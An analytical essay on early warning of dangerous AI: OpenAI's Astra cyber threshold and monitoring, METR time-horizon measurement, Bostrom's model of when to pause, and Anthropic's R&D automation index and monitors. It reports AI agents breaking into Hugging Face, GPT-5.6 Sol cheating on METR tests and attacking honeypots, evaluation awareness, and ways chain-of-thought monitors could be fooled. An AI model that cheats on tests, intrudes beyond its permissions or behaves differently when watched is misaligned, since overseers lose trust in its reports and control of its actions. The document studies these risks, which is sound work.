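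Neither the August nor the September announcement gave notice of a Critical model before it existed. By 7 August, OpenAI already had a version of Astra that was probably dangerous and was using it internally. OpenAI did well to act on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof, and to tell the public within a day. But its own rules call for safeguards during development, and some of its work with Astra did not meet the new security requirements, so OpenAI paused that work until it did.

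OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was on hold, and many workloads involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those computers first.

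OpenAI had also previously monitored only some of its training and testing, mainly the uses it thought riskiest. It now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is a lot, but a company could have committed it earlier.

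The threshold was not the only cause of this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause followed that incident. The break-in and the test results came so close together that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the company would have done in response to the test results alone.

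On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run after introducing new security requirements, but it still held back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests that tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used other safeguards, because someone who could make many attempts would probably still get past a model with that refusal rate. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

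The case also shows how quickly a test can become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. These demonstrations are better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, which showed only that it had reached the top of the scale.

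### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Crossing a threshold shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how fast it got there or how far away the next threshold is. METR, a research nonprofit that began as one of the groups testing GPT-4 before its release, tries to measure progress continuously. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

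METR first pays people to do the tasks. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. For most tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts every task six times, and software checks its answers. Models nearly always do well on tasks that take people a minute and badly on those that take days, so METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

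**log-odds of success = *b* × (log₂ time horizon − log₂ task length)**

Here *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, the right side is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27-minute tasks with 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 and takes about 3.4 halvings of task length, so each halving improves the odds by about half. If that rate held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of just under two minutes. METR doesn't report such figures, because measuring them properly would take many more short tasks and any faulty task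 would distort the result.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers a 50% success rate far too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the models' main problem is reliability, which this standard doesn't measure, and that the tasks cover software, not intelligence in general. A 50% standard is clearly too low for a business deciding whether to let an AI keep its accounts, but it can still be useful for warning. An AI that breaks into half the banks it attacks is dangerous, and anyone who can check the results can rerun an unreliable model until it succeeds.

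The time horizon is also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the model's chance on any one task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who already knew the program might be much quicker.

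Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, has more basic objections. The tasks involve no other people, rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources, and always have answers that a computer can check. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its staff's peers. He concludes that the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger humanity. This seems too harsh, because the graph can still measure change. If the tasks are unrealistic in the same way every year, a model that completes longer ones has still improved at something. But the graph alone can't reliably predict when superintelligence will arrive.

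### How the start date changes the forecast

When METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates, they rose roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. The lead-time formula needs just such a doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and its table gave different doubling times for different starting points:

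| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.2 years |

The last two columns are calculated from the second. Five doublings is a useful distance because the same table listed Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 320 minutes, which would grow to about 170 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Counting from the model's release in late November 2025, horizons would reach one month at the end of July 2028 if they followed the trend since 2019, or in mid-February 2027, more than 17 months sooner, if they followed the trend since 2024.

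A seven-year trend rests on more models, but it understates the current pace if progress has sped up. A two-year trend picks up a change sooner, but a few unusually good models can bend it, so the table alone can't settle which to use. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives some support to the faster figure. Epoch found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

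There is also reason to expect the faster trend to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes the pace to companies' rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. Spending that starts near zero can quickly grow tenfold, but it can't keep growing that fast for long once it is a large part of the budget.

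For anyone who needs lead time, wrongly planning by the 196-day trend is the more serious error, because the danger may arrive before a government has prepared for it. A government that wrongly plans by the 89-day trend prepares more than a year too early.

Even people close to the data have underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts of what AI would achieve that year. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

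### The ceiling at 16 hours

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 took people eight hours or more, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated within weeks of its release.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The upper end of the interval is 3.7 doublings above the lower end, which would represent about 15 months of progress if each doubling took four months.

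In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only five of the tasks took people 16 hours or longer. From then on, the graph could no longer show how fast the best models were improving, because a model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 would both solve nearly all the tasks.

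Cheating undermined the next measurement. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

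How METR counts cheating can determine whether a model's success rate is above the 50% line. Suppose a model honestly solves three of ten long tasks, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those three tasks are left out, and 60% if they count as solved. Each choice is defensible, because a model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly. The cheating is also a warning about the system's goals, and a single measure of capability leaves that out.

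METR has since relied more on other measures. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks over ten working days, including a contest to train a small language model faster on a limited budget. In July it had proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI gets more improvement for the money than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a similar training contest, where people spent an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A measure like this remains useful after a model first succeeds, because the model can always make the program a little faster. METR stresses that the human costs are very uncertain.

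On 20 November, METR published an update for public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These results offer some reassurance to anyone who feared that AI was about to take over research completely, but nobody has a trend for judgement, so it is hard to say how long the weakness will last.

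Outsiders see even these measurements only on terms that the developers set. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's report on Opus 5.5, although METR signed off on the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said it was protecting information that could help competitors, a hazard that Shevlane and colleagues had foreseen. They suggested that developers could tell one another when a model passed a high threshold and keep the detailed scores private until release. That would limit the help to rivals, but the warning would come late because developers would share nothing until a model had passed the threshold.

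### Test scores and ordinary work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend and a general index of AI ability were 41 and 33 times as long, and he says the gap has been growing.

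Part of the gap may arise because METR timed people who were new to the task. Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If a researcher at OpenAI does in 16 minutes what would take a newcomer 160, the remaining difference is about threefold. The tasks also differ, since a company's daily work is full of unclear instructions and half-finished programs, while a test has to be well defined enough for a computer to mark.

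A constant gap would only cause a delay. Thirty-three times is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, in about 20 months AI would do in the office what it now does in tests. The delay could even help early warning, since the tests would show an ability well before it had much effect on the world. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam thinks, the delay gets longer and the tests give more and more false alarms.

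But the delay applies to messy, supervised office work, and some dangerous tasks are more clear-cut. A program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't, and a model can try it thousands of times. In the same summer that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, OpenAI's experts found that it could attack real, well-protected software. The delay in office work may therefore offer little reassurance about hacking.

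### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements assume that a model does its best, or behaves as it normally would, during testing. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities included a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. Such a model could behave well only when it was being tested. In 2023 this was mostly a worry about future systems.

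Researchers have since observed this problem, which they call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts led by Bengio, reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Several developers describe the same behavior in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Some models have written, while working through a problem, that the situation looked like a test.

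Even a model with no intention of deceiving anyone might recognise a test, because many tests are short, artificial and oddly convenient. For example, a test might leave a secret file open in an otherwise empty office. The important question is whether the model behaves differently once it recognises the test, and researchers can investigate this by making the same test more or less realistic and comparing the results.

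Developers often learn of such recognition by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI also monitors Astra's chain of thought for unauthorised actions. Both uses depend on the text reflecting what the model is doing. A future model might do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read, or might learn in training to write whatever satisfies its monitors. People might not notice that they had lost this source of warning, because a monitor could find no problems either when there were none or when the text didn't show them.

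### Failing and passing

A model fails a safety test when it shows the dangerous ability or behaviour the testers were looking for. Evaluation awareness can lead a model to hide an ability, but it does little to weaken the evidence when the model shows one, because a model cannot show an ability it lacks. Astra's breakout from the browser is evidence of its ability whether or not it knew that experts were watching. Testers still have to rule out memorised answers and cheating, as OpenAI did by using newer flaws.

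A failed test of behaviour is somewhat harder to interpret. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", which were opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. This may be partly because the test told it to write attacks, so 56% is not an estimate of how often it would attack something during everyday tasks. But OpenAI now knows that its training had not removed the behaviour.

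Astra made no such attempts, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. How reassuring this is depends first on the number of trials. A model that misbehaved 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without misbehaving. A model that misbehaved once in a thousand tasks would have a 74% chance, and if customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about a thousand times.

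More trials would solve that problem, but they add little if the model can recognise a honeypot. OpenAI also monitors Astra in use rather than relying on the result alone. For the same reason, Shevlane and colleagues want testers to study what happens inside a model as well as its behaviour.

Even if a model isn't deceiving its testers, they may miss a dangerous ability because they haven't found the right way to ask. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did considerably better at some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Earlier tests had underestimated the same model. Testers can reduce this risk by training a copy of the model to do the dangerous task and by leaving a buffer below the danger level. They also have to repeat the tests when somebody finds a better way to use an old model, which was one purpose of the three-month interval in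 Anthropic's 2023 policy.

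## February 2026: Bostrom on when to pause

A company that learns its next system may be dangerous must still decide when to pause and for how long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long to delay launching superintelligence if safety work makes the launch less dangerous but people keep dying in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation but might also die during it. A better surgeon might become available later, but the patient could die waiting.

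The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. It leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation or whether digital minds have moral status. He considers these important but harder to analyze. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

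Counting only living people greatly raises the acceptable risk. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, or about 1,400 more years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone at once raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. By contrast, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

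### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. Before launch, 2.5% of people die each year (*m*₀ = 1/40). After a successful launch, about 0.07% do (*m*₁ = 1/1,400). The launch has some starting risk of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction, *g*, of the risk that remains. The best launch date is the one that gives living people the most years on average. Rearranging his solution gives a threshold, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to it:

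**acceptable risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)**

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold is 18.6%. At that level of risk, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, so the loss would be about as large as the gain.

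The best delay is 8.1 months if the starting risk is 20%, and 9.4 years if it is 50%. In both cases, people launch superintelligence once the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to 18.6%, which is slightly worse than the odds of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because people will still die if they decline superintelligence, whereas someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

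Very fast and very slow safety progress both shorten the best delay. From a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years if each year's work removes 90% of the risk, because little risk remains after that. If each year's work removes only 1%, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the two main cases change as Bostrom adds further assumptions, each on top of the last:

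| Assumptions, with 10% safety progress a year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are also worth less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient here because it shrinks the value of the centuries they might gain. Expecting a better life after launch makes them less patient. The last assumption makes them more cautious again, since it gives them less reason to risk the years they already expect for a chance at many more.

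An average also hides disagreement between people. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. By his basic formula, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

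Bostrom's fuller model no longer assumes that the system is ready to launch or that safety progress is steady. Phase 1 lasts until somebody could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment. Researchers have to work without the AGI system in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 they can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this access to bring a "safety windfall", which fades as they solve the easier problems.

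In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 35% after 3.6 months and to 26% after another year, but five more years would only reduce it to 20%. The best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%.

The same 1.3-year pause would achieve much less before AGI exists. If Phase 1 work removes 5% of the risk a year, the pause would lower the risk only from 50% to about 47%. At that rate, researchers would need seven years to reduce the risk as much as they would in the first 3.6 months of Phase 2. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning people should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

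How "swift" Phase 1 should be depends on the starting risk. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, the starting risk is 50%, and people could shorten Phase 1 as much as they liked. The best plan would be to skip all five years and launch after a 1.3-year pause. If the starting risk were 80%, it would be best to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 more. Anyone unsure whether the risk is 50% or 80% would therefore have little idea whether to hurry. Bostrom thinks people may in practice have more control over the pause than over when AGI arrives.

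He chose the rates of safety progress to illustrate a plausible pattern, and nobody has measured them. The windfall is probably real to some extent, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from guesses about it. But if it is small, the case for hurrying through Phase 1 is much weaker.

### Knowing when the ship has reached harbour

To pause at the right time, somebody has to know that Phase 2 has begun. Bostrom takes the start of Phase 2 as given and doesn't explain how anyone would recognise it. He comes closest when he lists ways a pause could backfire and warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again. He also grants in a footnote that there may be a series of advances and deployments rather than a single moment of launch.

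The need for a reliable sign is a fairly direct inference from Bostrom's model. In the scenario above, a company that didn't realise it had reached AGI might launch at a risk of 50% instead of 26%. A company that took its 1.3-year pause too early would gain about three percentage points of safety and might use up the public's patience. In the earlier illustration of what a warning is worth, a false alarm wasted only the preparation it prompted, but here it could also prevent the pause that was needed.

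Existing measurements, including METR's time horizons, don't give such a sign. A system could be better than people at programming but worse at judgement. Developers could agree on a capability threshold for the pause, but it would have to cover a wide range of abilities, and they would have to set it before seeing the system.

The sign might also have to come before AGI is finished. In the model, a system can cause the catastrophe only when people launch it, so researchers can study it safely for as long as they like. Bostrom allows for a higher death rate during the pause, for instance if weaker AI helps someone make a biological weapon. But companies already use their strongest models internally, and a sufficiently capable one might escape or do serious damage before launch. The pause would then have to begin before the system could do this, and people would need time to arrange it first.

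### Tests that a dangerous system can pass

In another version of the model, people don't know the risk of catastrophe when Phase 2 begins. It could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with an 80% risk fails the test 80% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

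In one scenario, the tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they bring the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The second result is also an improvement by the model's standard, because people gain more from the shorter wait than they lose from the slightly higher risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are "willing and able" to act on them.

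Bostrom assumes, however, that more dangerous systems fail more often. By the time of the first test, safety work would have cut the average risk from 50% to 40%, and a pass would reduce it to about 24%. If every dangerous system could pass on purpose, as in the treacherous turn he described in 2014, a pass would leave the average at 40%. A plan that launches early after repeated passes would then be most dangerous when the test results were best.

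### Who could stop, and for how long?

Bostrom considers three ways to pause. In one, a leading company uses up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new law and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He estimates the current lead at a few months, which might cover the 3.6 months of fastest safety progress in his scenario, but not the following year. To pause for longer, the company would need its rivals to stop too. Otherwise, it would have to launch at a higher risk.

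A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt the military or write rules that companies satisfy on paper without reducing the danger. It would also have to act quickly. The government in an earlier example took four months to decide, and by then the most productive 3.6 months would have passed.

An international agreement could cover all the leading projects, but some signatories might cheat, and strict enforcement could lead to totalitarian control. If the United States and China were equally advanced, Bostrom thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He says little about how long the negotiations would take. They would probably take longer than the pause itself, so they would have to start well before Phase 2.

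A pause also has to end, but people might reach each planned launch date and think "not today". Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Hardware could also improve during the pause, so AI might advance more suddenly afterwards. These dangers are a reason to agree beforehand on the conditions for both stopping and restarting.

### Has Bostrom changed his mind about delay?

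Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution" from the precautionary stance of Bostrom's 2014 book. This is partly because the paper asks a different question. Bostrom already pointed out in the book that concern for people now alive favours speed, since nearly all of them will otherwise be dead within a century. In 2003 he had also argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, but that argument counted future generations, so it is compatible with the one about people now alive.

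A more important difference is where he expects safety to come from. In 2014 he argued that people must solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists, and that good behaviour in a sandbox proves little. In 2026 he expects the fastest progress on safety once researchers have the real system in a restricted environment. The two views are consistent if the system in Phase 2 is still too weak to deceive its makers or resist them. Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined, so it is hard to tell whether he assumes this.

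In Bostrom's sparrow fable, the 2026 advice amounts to fetching the owl egg quickly and taming the chick before it can fly. This is reasonable if chicks are small and easy to handle, but the sparrows would still need to know how quickly they grow.

### What can wait for capable AI

Phase 2 relies partly on AI to help make itself safe, and perhaps people could leave many other problems to it as well. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a sceptic who thinks alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now. The sceptic argues that other preparations won't help if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, and won't be needed if it is aligned, because it can then solve the other problems itself.

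MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people can't always leave these problems to later AI systems. The problems include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and a race to seize resources in space. An intelligence explosion could bring many such problems in quick succession and force people into decisions that are hard to reverse.

Their argument suggests that a problem can wait if it will arise only after people have an AI they can trust, if nobody will have made an irreversible decision by then, and if those in charge will want good advice. Detailed rules for settling distant star systems might be able to wait, provided that nobody has claimed those systems first. Defences against a pathogen designed with a weaker AI can't wait, because the pathogen could arrive before the trustworthy AI does. Safeguards against a coup by whoever controls the leading system can't wait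 either, since whoever seized power might not want fair advice.

Preparations for a late pause clearly fail this test. People need inspectors, an agreed trigger and legal authority to stop a project before they can trust the AI, and these may take years to arrange. Alignment research is a mixed case because some of it may go faster in Phase 2, but researchers must by then have a way to check the AI's suggestions. Otherwise they are relying on the machine to be docile already, as in Good's proviso.

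### Criticism and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, where most of the published criticism concerned its moral starting point, the person-affecting view. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to flourish and the world not to end, and that the calculation ignores most of this. He also expected people to quote the paper loosely as support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view was correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thought it could be one part of a more plausible view, so it was worth working out what it implied. He conceded that people might well misuse the paper.

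Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was harsher. He said that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that the paper should have examined such an important assumption much more closely. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. This is true, but Habryka pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

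Other readers questioned the list of possible outcomes. One noted that a badly aligned AI, or one that served only a few powerful people, could trap many others in servitude. The model includes only death and a long life, so it omits outcomes people might consider worse than death. Another reader thought Bostrom should have estimated the chance that medicine would greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause as late as possible.

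The most informative criticism came from a reader who reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, their life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer delay would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in his basic table grew by at least four years. The rerun doesn't include a safety windfall, which could shorten these delays considerably. Without one, people with even this modest concern for future generations would want a pause far longer than any company's lead, and governments would have to sustain it for a decade.

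## 2025 and 2026: measuring how much AI research AI does

Bostrom's late pause has to begin at the right moment, which capability tests don't reliably identify. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. That share shows how far the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion has formed, while capability tests show only what the loop has produced so far.

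In Bostrom's second growth case from 2014, a chart of capability would not show that growth was about to speed up, but a record of who was doing the work would show the system's share rising towards half. In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues expect that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is done mainly on computers and often has clear measures of success. The share could therefore rise early, with AI doing much of the research while it was still worse than people at law or medicine.

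But AI could do a rising share of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Compilers took over nearly all the work of writing machine code decades ago, and programmers moved on to more ambitious programs. To give useful warning, a measure has to track how automation affects the pace of progress as well as how much of the work is automated.

### Fourteen indicators

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The indicators track the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and the "oversight gap" (the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets).

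| Type | Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Research skill | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a paper or choosing an idea to test |
| | Team comparisons | How people alone, AI alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks |
| | Sabotage drills | The percentage of deliberate attempts to subvert research that oversight systems catch |
| | Misalignment tests | How readily a model cheats, sabotages work or fakes good behaviour |
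| | Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views | How much time researchers think AI saves them on each kind of task |
| | High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run |
| Operations | Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on directing or checking AI |
| | Defects | Faults in AI's work, their severity, and when somebody found them |
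| | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour |
| Organisation | Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers |
| | Use of computing power | How a company divides its computers among research activities |
| | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending |
| | Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval |

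Scores on the skill tests should change first, since the tests show what AI could do before a company relies on it. They can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Measures of researchers' time and computing use change later, but they show changes in the company's actual work, such as researchers spending fewer hours writing code and more hours checking code that AI wrote.

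Most of the indicators are ambiguous on their own. A hypothetical company that spends $400 million a year on researchers and $600 million on computing has a capital share of 60%. If its computing bill rises to $3.6 billion, the share reaches 90%. This could mean that thousands of AI agents are doing research, or only that the company has trained a much larger model. Knowing how the company divides its computing power would help distinguish the two.

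Headcount could badly mislead a government that expects it to fall as AI takes over research. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, because each of them can direct more AI labour. Headcount could stay high or even rise until the last tasks that need people disappear. Layoffs at AI companies might therefore be one of the last signs to appear.

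Several indicators can also be used to compare safety research with research that makes AI more capable. If AI speeds up capabilities research more, the lead time shrinks and safety researchers get less done within it. There is some reason to expect this, because progress on safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

The most informative indicators are harder to collect. A company can easily survey its staff, but people may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Records of defects and subversion incidents would show much more about oversight, but to produce them a company must define a defect or an act of subversion, build systems to find them, and keep records that could embarrass it.

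Nobody has settled what reading on any of these measures should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) makes this criticism and adds that defect records are lagging indicators, since faults show up only after people have stopped looking closely. Anthropic now publishes several of these measures but has not proposed levels that would trigger limits. Unlike a capability threshold, the measures inform outsiders without committing anyone to act.

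### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Epoch AI scale used for the estimate. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic counts as Claude "leading" the work, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

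By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader then assigned the automation level.

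Using Claude makes it possible to rate so many tasks, but the investigator and the grader may share blind spots. Bostrom's treacherous turn suggests another problem, which is that a future model that wanted people to underestimate its role could easily mislead them, because it would be writing the estimate. Records of computing use and payroll would be a useful check because they don't depend on the model's honesty in this way.

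The rise is hard to interpret. Going from 1% to 26% takes nearly five doublings, but two more would take the index past 100%, so nobody can extend this trend as they might extend a trend in task length. The scale also has discrete levels, and around two-thirds of the work in August was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If Claude became slightly more reliable, staff might stop directing many of these tasks closely at about the same time, and the index could jump without a comparable jump in the pace of research.

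Anthropic also released figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. It passes about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, to people. People therefore see very little of the work directly, and the safety of the arrangement depends on how well the automated monitors choose what to show them. The sabotage drills that Chan and colleagues proposed in March would test how well the monitors choose.
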